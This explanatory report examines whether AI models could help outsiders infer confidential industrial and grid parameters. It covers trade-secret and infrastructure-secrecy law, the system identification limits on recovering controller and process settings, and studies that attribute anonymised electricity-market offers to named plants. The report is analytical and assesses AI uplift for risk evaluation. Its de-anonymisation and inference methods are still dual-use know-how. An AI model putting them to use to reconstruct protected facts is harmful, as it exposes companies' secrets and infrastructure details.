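# AI-assisted inference of confidential industrial and infrastructure parameters from observable data

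## Which industrial and infrastructure facts are confidential, and what outsiders can observe

Companies and utilities keep many technical facts about their operations confidential. A chemical manufacturer protects its process recipe (the sequence of temperatures, times, flows and other settings it uses to make a product). A power company withholds its controller settings and much of its grid topology (which points of the network connect to which). But running a plant or grid always leaves traces, such as power use, heat, noise, published market figures and regulatory filings. Someone who knows the industry can sometimes infer the confidential facts from these traces.

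AI models that search, write code and analyse data may let people without specialist training reconstruct confidential facts that used to take an expert, which would make knowledge of the industry matter less. People who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities use the term "uplift" for how much better someone does a task with a model than with the tools they already had. Uplift may differ with the fact being inferred, such as a recipe or a grid map, and with the evidence available, such as a published price table or the hum of a motor. Any assessment of uplift therefore has to start with which facts are confidential and what traces of them outsiders can observe.

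### How a control loop works

An industrial control system consists of the sensors, controllers and software that run a physical process such as water treatment or power generation. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its 2023 guide to securing such systems. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller works out a command from the reading and a stored target, called the set point. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command.

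Suppose a tank of liquid should stay at 70 degrees. A thermometer reports the temperature, the controller works out how much heat the tank needs, and a heater supplies it. The simplest rule makes the heat proportional to the shortfall:

heater power = gain × (set point − measured temperature)

If a tank heater has a set point of 70 degrees and a gain of two kilowatts per degree, it draws eight kilowatts when the tank reads 66 degrees. Many real controllers add further terms to keep the tank from settling below its target, but this simple rule is enough to distinguish settings from measurements. The set point and gain are settings, which the owner may keep private. The temperature and power draw are measurements, which the system records as it runs. Engineers call this stream of measurements telemetry and the database that stores it a historian. Large plants have many control loops, which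 cycle at intervals ranging from a few milliseconds to a few minutes. Some are nested, so that one loop determines the set point of another. In a chemical reactor, the schedule of set points over a batch is a large part of the recipe.

An outsider who saw the 66 degrees and the eight kilowatts could not simply read off the settings, because a set point of 68 with a gain of four would produce the same pair of numbers. (Whether the available data could determine a setting uniquely, even without noise, is the question of identifiability.)

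*Principles of operational technology cyber security* (2024), written by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with agencies from eight other countries, draws a similar line between engineering configuration data, such as logic diagrams and schematics, and momentary values, such as voltage or pressure. Configuration data is unlikely to change in five years and may last 20 or more. A pressure reading is out of date within moments, but the agencies want operators to protect it too because it can give insight into how the control system works. They do not estimate how much insight it gives or who could gain it.

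In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners repeated the distinction in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* and added temperatures and flow rates to the list of short-lived values. They also noted that if an operator trains an AI model on such readings, the model may retain them in statistical form for longer than anyone intended.

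### Why owners and regulators keep the facts confidential

The reasons for secrecy differ, as do the rules, but the most familiar reason is commercial advantage. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), engineering information of almost any form, including methods, processes and designs, can be a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it "through proper means". A typical example would be the temperature schedule a manufacturer uses to cure a coating. The protection has no fixed term and lasts as long as the information stays secret.

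Other facts are confidential because disclosing them would distort a market. Power stations in many regions compete by offering electricity at a price, and a rival that knew those offers in advance could adjust its own. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, therefore protects bids and offers that identify a specific company or generating unit, as well as the output levels it calculates for each unit. According to ERCOT's *Items Considered Protected Information* (2020), this protection expires 60 days after the operating day for the output levels and for part of the bid and offer data.

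A third body of rules concerns security. The US energy regulator, FERC, restricts specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about critical infrastructure when it relates details of how energy is produced or moved, could help a person plan an attack, and is exempt from freedom-of-information requests (*Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)*, 2020). A drawing of how the equipment inside a substation connects would be an example. Information that simply gives a facility's general location does not qualify. A designation lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it. In Texas, the protocols in force since August 2026 list market-sensitive "Protected Information" and critical infrastructure information under separate headings (ERCOT, 2026).

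A single fact can fall under more than one of these regimes. How fast a power station can raise its output interests both the owner's competitors and the engineers who plan for sudden failures on the grid. The overlap matters because the regimes protect information for different lengths of time. A sixty-day delay is sensible for a price, which loses most of its commercial value once the market has moved on, but the station's physical limits will not have changed by then. If outsiders can infer those limits from the released offers, a rule that regulators wrote to protect competition also unintentionally determines how long the limits stay hidden.

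The federal security rule, which covers information that the regulator has received or generated, has a different kind of gap. In *NPRR Comments* (2019), on a proposed change to its own protocols, the Texas grid operator ERCOT observed that the federal regulations do not cover infrastructure information that another party has generated but not yet submitted to a federal agency. On that reading, an outsider's reconstruction of a network would fall outside the rule, however closely it resembled a designated drawing.

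### What outsiders can observe

Much of the relevant data is public because the law requires it. In Texas, *16 Tex. Admin. Code § 25.506* requires the grid operator to post aggregated figures two days after the event, including actual demand, actual generator output and energy offers in the form of supply curves. Figures for individual companies generally follow after 60 days. The purpose is to keep the market fair by giving every participant the same numbers. Patents, trade journals and regulatory filings are also public. Published data tends to be regular and labelled and costs little to obtain, so it is the natural starting point for someone with no special access. However, the publisher has often averaged it, delayed it or removed the names, which makes it less useful to that person.

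Leaked data has left its owner's control without the owner's consent. According to multinational guidance from ASD's ACSC, adversaries often do not need to enter the well-defended control system, because copies of its data are also held elsewhere, such as by vendors and consultants or in ordinary office systems. How much is left to infer varies greatly between leaks. A leaked recipe can simply be read, whereas a file of unlabelled sensor readings may be useless to anyone who cannot tell what the numbers measure.

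Facilities also emit physical traces that outsiders can observe. Engineers call such a trace a side channel when it is unintended and carries information about what a machine is doing. Sound and power use are the standard examples, but physical traces also include heat and anything visible from the air. Nobody decides to release these traces, and no regulator delays them. Collecting them requires an instrument in the right place, which a language model does not provide. AI can help with this data only after someone has made a recording or bought an image.

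### Inferring a fact and stealing it

Someone who infers a company's recipe, rather than copying it from the company's server, has only an estimate, which may be wrong in ways they cannot see. The law also treats inference and copying differently, although the legal boundary between them is less clear than the technical one.

The United States Code lists theft, bribery and espionage among the "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret, and expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive similarly permits independent discovery, as well as the study or disassembly of a product that is on public sale or lawfully held by the person studying it. But it forbids the unauthorised copying of files that contain a secret "or from which the trade secret can be deduced". Someone who infers a recipe from stolen telemetry has therefore acquired it unlawfully,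 even if none of the stolen files stated the recipe.

The best-known dispute over inference from a physical trace began in March 1969, when two photographers in Texas took sixteen pictures from an aeroplane of a methanol plant that DuPont was building. The plant had no roof yet, and DuPont argued that the pictures would let "a skilled person" deduce its secret process. The photographers replied that they had flown in public airspace, had not trespassed and had broken no confidence. Judge Goldberg (1970), writing for a federal appeals court in *E.I. duPont deNemours & Company, Inc. v. Rolfe Christopher et al*, sided with DuPont. He held that a competitor may work out a process from the finished product or by its own research, but that photographing a half-built plant from the air was an improper way to avoid that work, and that a company could not be expected to roof over a construction site.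 The ruling settled only that DuPont had a valid claim, so no one had to show whether a skilled person could have recovered the process from the photographs, or how accurately.

AI now puts in doubt the assumption in DuPont's phrase that the deduction requires a skilled person. Lawyers have begun to argue over what follows if it no longer does. A fact that other people can readily ascertain is not a trade secret, so a model that made reconstruction easy would weaken the legal protection as well as the practical one. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), the attorney Avery Williams says that if a man "coding in his basement" can find the information with a general-purpose model, its owner would struggle to claim that it was hard to ascertain. The owner's position would be quite different if finding it took a team of research scientists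 with a model adapted for the purpose.

IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026), a legal commentary from April, found no reported decision on whether information loses protection because AI can reconstruct it from public data. Some commentators expect most trade secrets to disappear this way. The commentary says it is too early to tell, and adds that a secret AI can easily assemble from public sources arguably never deserved protection. Neither article gives an example of a model actually reconstructing an industrial secret, so the legal arguments depend on a capability that others have to measure.

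### Process comprehension

The most direct explanation of why skill mattered so much comes from research on control system security. *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (Green, Krotofil and Abbasi, 2017) notes that people in the field describe exploiting industrial control systems as both easy and impossible. Many devices have weak built-in security, which supports the first view. But the paper argues that having access to a control system is not the same as understanding the process it controls, and that a person with few resources who relied only on public tools would be unlikely to understand the process well enough to cause a chosen physical effect unnoticed.

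They coined the term process comprehension for the missing understanding of the characteristics and components by which a system safely delivers its service, such as clean water. It covers the physical side of the plant as well as the computers. Someone who has it understands a particular process well enough to predict what a change to it would do. This takes much more than inferring a single number. Someone might correctly estimate the gain of the heated tank's controller and still not know what the tank is for, what happens downstream when it cools, or which alarm sounds first.

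Green and colleagues give two reasons why outsiders find this knowledge hard to acquire. Components are proprietary and come from many vendors, so open tools for gathering information about them are not readily available. Public sources also contain little of the specialised knowledge, which people mostly gain through hands-on work in real facilities. This argument rests on professional experience rather than measurement, and it dates from 2017, before general-purpose language models. A model trained on engineering textbooks and manuals may well supply the general knowledge that a novice lacks, but it has no obvious way to supply details of a particular plant that were never written down anywhere the model or the novice could access.

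### Four ways in which AI might help

"Reconstructing" a confidential fact is really several jobs, and a model could be good at one and poor at the next.

The first step is finding the data, which means knowing that a regulator publishes a certain table or that an old filing contains a relevant figure. Lawyers who worry about trade secrets mostly mean this step when they describe AI piecing together public information. A practised researcher can do the same work more slowly, so AI may mainly save time, though a novice who does not know that a record exists could gain more.

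The next step is interpreting the data, which is closer to process comprehension. Someone has to decide what a column of figures measures, in which units, and whether a sudden drop means a fault, a holiday or a broken sensor. According to CISA's guidance, even operators who train AI on their own plant data need specialised domain knowledge to prepare it, partly because industrial sites have so much outdated and custom-built equipment. An outsider starts with less of that knowledge and usually has worse data.

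Fitting a model to the data is the most mathematical part and the least new. Engineers call it system identification, which means estimating a mathematical model of a system from its recorded inputs and outputs. Ordinary statistical methods estimate parameters directly, and CISA notes that operators of critical infrastructure have used statistical modelling and machine learning for many years. Specialists can do this without a chatbot, but a language model might make it possible for someone who has never heard of these methods, by choosing a suitable one and writing the code. An experiment is therefore evidence of uplift only if it shows that a layperson recovered a parameter with an AI model's help, not just that an algorithm recovered it.

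The last job, checking the result, may be the hardest for an outsider. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false answers, so CISA advises plant staff to validate AI outputs against other instruments or even their own senses. Researchers testing a method can score it against true values they have held back. An outsider has neither access to the plant nor the true values, and can check only whether the fitted model agrees with the available data. That agreement may prove very little. In a steady record of 66 degrees and eight kilowatts, the controller with a set point of 70 and the controller with a set point of 68 fit equally well. Their outputs differ only when the temperature changes. At 64 degrees, one calls for 12 kilowatts and the other for 16. Until the record includes such a change, a confident answer from either an AI model or an expert would be a guess.

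## What system identification theory says can be recovered

Two different controllers fitted the steady record of 66 degrees and eight kilowatts equally well. Control engineers have studied such ambiguities since the late 1950s as part of system identification theory. They can use the theory to work out which parameters a record determines, how precisely, and under what assumptions.

Most people who use the theory are a plant's own engineers, who, unlike an outsider, know how the plant was built and can vary its inputs to see what happens. But the same mathematics applies to an outsider or an AI model, so it can separate the difficulties that a more capable analyst could overcome from those that no analyst could.

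### Choosing, fitting and checking a model

Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification* describes the standard procedure, in which an engineer chooses a family of candidate models, picks the one that best fits the data, and tests it on data not used to choose it.

The family, or model structure, is an equation with blanks in it. Suppose that cool water flows into the heated tank and warm water flows out. A simple structure would be:

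y[t+1] = a·y[t] + b·u[t]

Here y is how many degrees warmer the tank is than the incoming water, u is the heater power in kilowatts, and t is the time in minutes. The unknowns are a, the share of its extra warmth that the tank keeps each minute, and b, the number of degrees each kilowatt adds per minute. In this example, the true values are a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, which would suit a tank of about 29 litres that replaces a tenth of its water every minute.

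To fit the model, the engineer uses trial values of a and b to predict each temperature from the reading before it, and adds up the squared errors:

sum of (y[t+1] − a·y[t] − b·u[t])²

The best-fitting pair is the one with the smallest sum. A formula finds it directly for an equation this simple, but more complicated structures require a search.

A good fit proves little on its own, because a model with enough adjustable parameters will fit almost any record, noise included. Ljung gives several formulas for how much worse the model should do on new data. In one of them, for a model with d parameters fitted to N readings, the mean squared errors are related by:

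expected error on fresh data ≈ error on fitted data × (1 + d/N) / (1 − d/N)

With 100 readings, the tank's two-parameter model has an error about 4% larger on fresh data than on the data it was fitted to. With 50 parameters, the error on fresh data would be three times as large, which is why engineers keep some data back for testing. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) states that many models can explain any given record, and that the only test of their usefulness is how well they generalise to unseen data. That test is reasonable for an engineer who wants a useful model, but passing it gives less assurance that the estimate of b is close to the true value.

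### White, grey and black boxes

Model structures differ in how much physics they include. In a white-box model, every equation and number comes from known physical laws and separate measurements, so nothing has to be fitted. A black-box model is a flexible formula, such as a neural network, with no physical knowledge in it. Grey-box models lie in between. The tank equation is a grey-box model because its form comes from the physics of heating water but the values of a and b have to come from data.

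A little knowledge of physics can greatly improve a model fitted to data. In Ljung's example, an engineer records the voltage on an immersion heater and the temperature of the water, and tries to fit a linear model that predicts temperature from voltage. The model fails because the heat depends on the heater's power, which rises with the square of the voltage. Squaring the voltage before fitting solves the problem.

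Someone who wants a confidential parameter usually needs a grey-box model. A black-box model might predict the tank's temperature very well from a weighted mix of the last ten readings, but none of the ten weights would be the tank's volume. Rufolo, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for System Identification*, go further and train a network to predict a system's outputs without estimating an explicit model. But Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, warn that even with a grey-box model, an experiment may not reveal all the physical parameters, and any flaw in the assumed physics can corrupt the estimates of those it does reveal.

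They are also harder to fit. Ljung reports tests on linear grey-box models with six physical parameters, in which searches from random starting values found the best fit between 0% and 18% of the time. The other searches stopped at values that no small adjustment would improve, although better values existed elsewhere. The difficulty comes from the computation rather than the data. Ljung and a colleague proved that if a model's parameters are uniquely recoverable, algebra can turn the search into a simple regression, although the algebra may be impractically long for large models and noise can bias the result. More computing power or better starting values would help, and a capable AI model might too.

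### Why a steady record is not enough

Suppose the heater runs at eight kilowatts for a week and the tank settles at 66 degrees, with the incoming water at 26. Then y stays at 40, and since y[t+1] equals y[t], the tank equation reduces to:

y / u = b / (1 − a)

In the record, this ratio is 40 / 8 = 5. The true values give 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, but a = 0.8 and b = 1.0 also give 1.0 / 0.2 = 5. Those values describe a tank half the size, about 14 litres, that replaces a fifth of its water every minute. Both tanks pass about 2.9 litres a minute, and the steady record determines only this flow, whether it covers a week or a year.

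A change of input separates them. If the heater goes up to ten kilowatts, both tanks eventually settle at 50 degrees above the incoming water, but the smaller one gets there faster:

| Minutes after the change | 29-litre tank (a = 0.9, b = 0.5) | 14-litre tank (a = 0.8, b = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 41.0 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 41.9 | 43.6 |
| Eventually | 50.0 | 50.0 |

One minute of change is enough to solve for both parameters. Before the change, 40 = 40a + 8b. If the next reading is 41, then 41 = 40a + 10b. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 1 = 2b, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.9.

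Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues, in *Identification and the information matrix*, distinguish two conditions for recovering a parameter. The model must be identifiable, by which they mean that different parameter values would lead to different predictions. The data must also be informative, which means varied enough to bring out the difference. The tank equation is identifiable, so the steady record fails only because it is uninformative. For this equation, the second condition comes down to whether the following number is zero, where Σ means a sum over the whole record:

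D = Σy² · Σu² − (Σy·u)²

If y is always five times u, D is zero no matter how long the record is, and infinitely many pairs of a and b fit the data equally well. For the two minutes on either side of the heater change, D is 6,400.

Engineers call an input persistently exciting when it varies enough to reveal a system's behaviour. Without noise, a very short record of such an input and the system's response can be enough. According to a formula in Sivaranjani and colleagues' survey, five readings of a suitably varied input and the resulting temperatures would be enough to check whether any other two-reading record could have come from the same tank.

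### What feedback hides

A plant's own engineers can change the heater power to see what happens, but an outsider has to wait for it to change. In a working plant, the power usually changes because a controller is reacting to the temperature.

Suppose a controller supplies eight kilowatts when the tank is at 66 degrees, and 0.4 kilowatts less for every degree above that. Let y and u now mean departures from these usual values, which obey the same tank equation. The controller's rule is then u = −K·y, with a gain K of 0.4, and putting it into the tank equation gives:

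y[t+1] = (a − b·K) · y[t]

With the true values, a − bK is 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If a surge of hot water leaves the tank 10 degrees too warm, it will be 7 degrees too warm a minute later and 4.9 degrees too warm the minute after that. A 57-litre tank that replaces a fifth of its water every minute has a = 0.8 and b = 0.25. Under the same controller, its a − bK is 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.4, which is also 0.7, so it cools in exactly the same way. An outsider who sees only the temperature learns that a − bK is 0.7 and nothing else about a, b or K.

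An analyst who could also see the heater power would learn K at once, because the power falls by 0.4 kilowatts for each degree the temperature rises. The tank's own parameters, a and b, would still be hidden. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) made this point in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, using almost the same equation. In the tank's notation, an analyst can add any number to b, add K times that number to a, and fit the data just as well. They note that knowing the controller's gain is "of no help". This is because u is always −0.4 times y, so D is zero again.

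Besides failing to tell the tanks apart, a careless analyst could get the heater's effect backwards. The controller raises the heater's power when the water cools, so the data show cooler water whenever the heater is working harder. Someone who simply compared the two columns of data might conclude that each extra kilowatt cools the tank by 2.5 degrees. Gustavsson and colleagues show that some standard statistical methods produce the same error when applied directly to feedback data, recovering the inverse of the controller's rule instead of the process.

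Their paper also gives solutions. Someone who already knows a can work out b. Otherwise, the loop needs some variation that does not come from the fixed rule, such as an operator adjusting the heater by hand or a switch between two controller settings. If the gain doubled to 0.8, in one minute the 29-litre tank would cool from ten degrees too warm to five, and the 57-litre tank from ten to six. Lecture slides by Pelckmans (2010) give the same two remedies, an outside input and a shifting controller.

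Sometimes the controller's complexity is enough to distinguish the two tanks. If the controller reacted to the temperature a minute late, the equation would become y[t+1] = a·y[t] − bK·y[t−1]. The two coefficients would then be 0.9 and −0.2 for the 29-litre tank but 0.8 and −0.1 for the 57-litre tank, and ordinary disturbances would reveal the difference. Gevers and colleagues proved an exact trade-off in which a more complex controller reduces the outside variation required.

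Which parameters can be recovered depends as much on which signals the observer sees as on which ones vary. Suppose an outsider knows when and by how much the operator changes the set point, but sees only the resulting temperatures. They can recover a, but b and K only as the product b × K, because halving b and doubling the controller gain K would produce the same temperatures. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) reports the same pattern in a similar loop, where an analyst can recover the speed of the process but cannot separate its gain from the controller's without already knowing one of them.

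Newer methods handle more difficult plants but still require this information. *Closed-Loop Identification of Periodically Time-Varying Systems via Cyclic Reformulation* (2026) recovers the parameters of a plant whose behaviour changes in a repeating cycle, even if the plant would be unstable without its controller. The method requires the set-point signal, the input, the output, the length of the cycle, the complexity of the plant and a full description of the controller. An outsider would be unlikely to have even half of this information, though the plant's own engineers may have all of it.

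Gustavsson and colleagues also show that an analyst generally cannot tell from feedback data alone whether the data were sufficient. That depends on how complex the real system is, which the analyst has to know from another source. An analyst who had settled on 57 litres for the 29-litre tank could not discover the error from the tank's record alone.

### Noise, unseen inputs and drift

The tank examples so far have had perfect thermometers. Random noise makes every estimate uncertain, but in standard cases the uncertainty shrinks as data accumulates, in proportion to the square root of the number of readings. Ten times the precision therefore needs a hundred times the data. If 100 one-minute readings gave b to within 0.1, getting it to within 0.01 would take 10,000 readings, or about a week. Getting it to within 0.001 would take a million, or nearly two years. (The same arithmetic applies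 to noise that an owner adds on purpose.)

A better method cannot improve on this rate by much. The Cramér–Rao inequality sets a minimum variance for any unbiased estimate (one that is right on average), and Gustavsson and colleagues note that maximum likelihood, a standard method, reaches this minimum when the record is long. An AI model can therefore add little to the fitting once someone has chosen the right equation and has plenty of data. It could still help with choosing the equation, a step that relies heavily on experts, as Rufolo and colleagues point out.

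More data does not correct every kind of error. The tank may respond to things that nobody recorded. If these are unrelated to the heater, their effects on a simple linear model tend to average out. But if a nearby pipe warms up whenever the heater runs, and adds 0.2 degrees per kilowatt to the tank, the analyst will find b = 0.7 instead of 0.5, and a longer record will make them more confident in that wrong estimate.

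Schoukens and Ljung use a squared input to show that even unrelated disturbances can cause a lasting error in nonlinear systems. If the immersion heater's voltage swings between 9 and 11 while the log shows a steady 10, the heater delivers 1% more power than the logged voltage would give, because power depends on the square of the voltage and the average of 9² and 11² is 101, not 100.

Feedback makes unmeasured disturbances harder to deal with because the controller reacts to them, so the heater power becomes correlated with them. Enqvist's university lecture course, *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, demonstrates this with 10,000 samples from a simple process under feedback. A model with the right equation for the process but too simple a description of the noise gave a biased estimate, while a model with a suitable description of the noise gave an accurate one from the same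 kind of data. An expert analyst can fix this error too, but only if they suspect it is there.

Drift limits how long anyone can usefully collect data. Over two years, scale might build up on the heater and reduce b from 0.5 to 0.4. A fit to the whole record would then return a value in between, which might not describe the tank during any period of interest. An analyst can let the parameters change over time, but then there is less data to estimate each value. Sivaranjani and colleagues still list time-varying systems among the challenges for future research.

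### Why a model that predicts well can be wrong

If the tank's thermometer took a reading every second, the rule "the next reading will equal this one" would almost always be nearly right because the temperature changes slowly, even though the rule contains no information about the heater or the size of the tank. Schoukens and Ljung point out that even a very simple model can often predict one step ahead if the readings are close enough together. Simulation is a harder test because the model has to calculate the whole course of the temperature from the inputs alone, without correction from new measurements. Schoukens and Ljung warn that a model can predict well and still fail completely at simulation.

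Neither test would expose the wrong tank if the record lacked the variation needed to tell the two apart. Under the fixed controller, the models of the 29-litre and 57-litre tanks both predict that a ten-degree excess will fall to seven. They would also predict fresh data equally well, as long as the same controller was running. Validation on held-back data detects a model that has fitted noise, but it cannot distinguish two models that make the same predictions in both halves of the record. Their predictions would differ only if something changed, such as the controller's gain, so even a perfect forecast of normal operation is poor evidence that the model describes the process correctly.

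The best forecast may not correspond to any one set of parameters. Butera, De Felice and colleagues show in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026) that when several processes could have produced a series, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is an average of their predictions, weighted by how likely each process is. Suppose an analyst has seen only the steady record and thinks the 29-litre and 14-litre tanks are equally likely. When the heater goes up to ten kilowatts, one tank would reach 41 degrees above the incoming water after a minute and the other would reach 42. The analyst's best forecast is 41.5 degrees, which matches neither tank.

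### What outside knowledge can add

It follows that no AI model, however capable, can recover from a record what the record does not determine. If two tanks produce identical records, any method must return the same answer for both, or choose at random with the same probabilities for both. A method that always picks the 29-litre tank is always wrong about the other one. Averaged over the two tanks, no method can be right more than half the time.

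Besides the record, an analyst can use physics, catalogues and common sense, which can narrow the possibilities a great deal. An outsider who sees both the temperature and the heater power under the fixed controller knows that K = 0.4 and that a − 0.4b = 0.7. Infinitely many pairs of a and b satisfy that equation, but some are physically impossible. The heater must warm the water, so b is above zero, and the tank loses some of its extra warmth, so a is below one. These two facts confine b to between 0 and 0.75, and a to between 0.7 and 1.

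A rough idea of the supply temperature helps much more. The 29-litre tank needs eight kilowatts to hold its water 40 degrees above the supply. The 57-litre tank replaces far more water each minute, so eight kilowatts would warm it by only ten degrees and its supply would have to arrive at 56 degrees, which is too hot for a cold tap. An outsider who assumes only that the supply is between 20 and 30 degrees can calculate that a lies between 0.89 and 0.91 and b between about 0.48 and 0.52. This fixes the tank's size to within a few per cent, whereas the feedback record left it undetermined.

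This does not contradict the mathematical limit, because the missing information came from outside the record. Ljung recommends using physical insight this way, since a smaller set of candidate models makes the fit less sensitive to noise. Providing such insight is also the most plausible way for a general-purpose AI model to help a novice. An AI model that has learned typical tank sizes, supply temperatures and controller settings from manuals could supply assumptions that used to require an engineer. Experiments must determine how well language models do this when they fit equations to real data.

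However, the answer is then only as good as the assumption. Suppose the plant really has the 57-litre tank and saves energy by using waste heat from another process to preheat its water supply to 56 degrees. An outsider who assumes ordinary tap water will conclude, with a narrow range and a perfect fit, that the tank holds about 29 litres. They cannot detect the error from the temperature or power readings.

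Typical values are therefore most useful for typical equipment. If a company bought a standard heater and left the controller on its factory settings, an outsider with a catalogue may estimate the parameters very closely and hardly need the observed data. But a trade secret is often valuable because the company does something its competitors would not expect, such as running a reactor hotter than the textbooks advise. If the data do not determine that temperature, an analyst who assumes the usual value will miss the one the company actually uses.

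## Tests on published electricity market and grid data

Electricity markets are useful for testing how much outside knowledge can add to a record. Market operators publish millions of offers and prices, some without names, and government agencies publish records that name the same power stations. In a few markets the names behind the offers are also public, so researchers can measure how often an inference is right.

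Most of the confidential facts in these records are commercial, such as which company made which offer. Researchers have also tried to infer physical facts, including grid topology, from electricity prices, but they used small simulated networks.

### Why operators publish offers

A wholesale electricity market is an auction that repeats every hour or more often. Owners of power stations offer quantities of electricity at stated prices, and the operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough to meet demand. In many markets, the last offer it accepts sets the price for everyone. Suppose three stations each offer 100 megawatts, at $20, $30 and $60 per megawatt-hour (the energy that one megawatt supplies in an hour), and a fourth offers at $200. If demand is 250 megawatts, the operator needs the three cheapest stations and pays all of them $60. If the owner of the $60 station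 had known that the next offer was $200, it could have asked for $199, more than tripling the price, and still sold the same amount.

Published offers help outsiders notice this kind of behaviour. Ravi (2026), in *Your bids are showing*, notes that market monitors, academic researchers and traders all use the Texas offer records, partly to check whether owners are withholding power by pricing it too high to sell. But the same records could also help owners find the gap. Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, explain that in theory better information should make companies compete harder in a single auction. When the same few companies meet every hour, it can also help them settle on high prices and notice when one of them undercuts the others.

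Niefer (2014), in *Information and Competition in Electric Power Markets*, concludes that a policymaker may find it hard to tell whether a given disclosure does more good than harm. Regulators have reached different conclusions. In 2013 the European Commission required electricity companies to disclose outages and the output of individual power stations. The US regulator, FERC, considered wider disclosure in natural gas markets in 2012, but dropped the idea in 2015 after the Justice Department warned that such disclosure could help companies coordinate.

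An owner may want to keep private which offers are its own, the dates on which a generating unit was out of service, and the unit's price profile. The outage dates reveal the unit's maintenance schedule and breakdowns. Ravi measures the price profile as the share of the unit's capacity offered at $250 per megawatt-hour or more.

Operators try to protect these facts while still publishing data. ERCOT, the Texas operator, names each unit but waits 60 days to publish. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, waits four months and replaces the names with codes that it changes every year. Other releases give only totals over many units. In each case, operators make assumptions about what readers can work out, and until recently hardly anyone had tested those assumptions.

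### Rivals who recognised each other in Alberta

Disclosure rules in the Canadian province of Alberta unintentionally created something close to an experiment. From July 2000 to May 2017, the province's market operator published the price and quantity of every offer within about ten minutes of the end of each hour, but withheld the companies' names for 60 days. Five companies controlled roughly two-thirds of the generating capacity, and all five could revise their offers until two hours before the electricity was due.

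Brown and colleagues asked whether these companies could recognise one another's offers in the nameless lists. Some companies priced their offers in distinctive patterns. For offers above $100 between January 2011 and June 2013, rivals that attributed every offer matching one company's pattern to that company would have been right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the rival. For another company, three rivals would have been right only about a third of the time, because a fourth rival's offers often looked similar. The fourth rival could exclude its own offers and would have been right 80% of the time.

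The more recognisable company stopped using its pattern in August 2013, the same month that Alberta's market monitor accused companies of marking their offers so that rivals would recognise them. The timing suggests that the pattern did not come only from the company's equipment. A pattern alone does not show intent, because a generator of an unusual size may produce offers of an unusual size.

The evidence that companies could identify their rivals is a good deal stronger than the evidence that they acted on that knowledge. Because of the two-hour deadline, a company could not respond to a rival's change until four hours later. Two of the three large companies that Brown and colleagues studied were more likely to change their high-priced offers after that delay. The probability rose by 2.5 percentage points for one, from an average of about 12%, and by 2.2 points for the other, from an average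 of about 6%. A company that could not tell its rivals apart should react to all of them alike. Only one of the three showed a statistically significant overall difference between its reactions to particular large rivals and its reaction to everyone else.

The cost to consumers may have been large. Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas, in *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, used confidential records of when each company changed each offer between 2010 and 2015. They undid the price changes that companies had made after seeing the last available list, and recalculated the market price for all 52,584 hours. The actual price was on average 2.48 Canadian dollars per megawatt-hour (about 4.2%) higher, which added about 1.14 billion dollars to the value of the electricity consumed. Late changes raised the price in 14% of hours, lowered it in 23% and made no difference in the rest,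 but the increases were much bigger than the reductions.

For example, on one morning in September 2011, the list published shortly after 6 a.m. contained no offers between $620 and about $955. Within the hour, companies had moved 542 megawatts of later offers to prices between $920 and just over $955, near the top of the gap. The price for the affected hour was about $849, compared with $295 in the recalculation. To make such a move, a company needed to know where the gap was, but not who had made any of the offers.

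The 4.2% is therefore an estimate of what fast publication cost, and nobody has measured how much of it came from recognising rivals. It could be too high, because Olmstead and colleagues could not see why a company had changed an offer and may have counted some changes that would have happened anyway, or too low, because they left out any influence of earlier lists. Two of the three authors worked for the market monitor, which had used an earlier version of the analysis when it asked the regulator to end the publication.

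The regulator agreed in May 2017. It found that the list had helped companies raise prices under certain conditions, but that the evidence did not show it had helped them coordinate in any specific instance. According to Olmstead and colleagues, Brown and Eckert (2019) found in *Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets* that some companies could have expected higher profits from different offers. This casts some doubt on the explanation that each company was acting independently to maximize its own profit.

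Alberta's companies were unusually well placed to work out the missing names because they had three advantages that an outsider lacks. They had met the same few competitors in thousands of auctions, they knew roughly what each company paid to produce electricity, and they could check their guesses when the names were published after 60 days.

### Matching masked offers to named plants

In a November 2026 study, Ravi, an independent researcher in Texas, tested what an outsider could do with public data alone. Ravi took ERCOT's offer records from January 2024 to September 2026 and masked them according to PJM's published rules, replacing each name with a code that changed every year. Where the rules were vague, Ravi chose the interpretation that gave an attacker less information. A program then tried to match each code to a power plant, using federal records of the equipment and operation of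 plants across the country.

The study used Texas because ERCOT publishes the names, which provide the correct answers for scoring an inference. PJM's data lacks them, so a researcher could not tell whether 5% or 95% of the matches were right. The names were available for scoring the 2025 and 2026 matches, but the program had no access to them.

Good ground truth was still hard to obtain, because ERCOT's names are often abbreviations that do not clearly identify a plant. Ravi checked the evidence for each name by hand and discarded any that could fit more than one plant. This left 366 of the 1,336 units that offered power at some point in 2025. The results cover only those 366, and the success rate among the other units could be higher or lower.

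| | 2025 | 2026 (to September) |
|---|---|---|
| Units with a known plant | 366 | 322 |
| Right plant ranked first | 25% | 15% |
| Share of capacity in those correctly placed units | 32% | 20% |
| Right plant among the top five | 45% | 39% |

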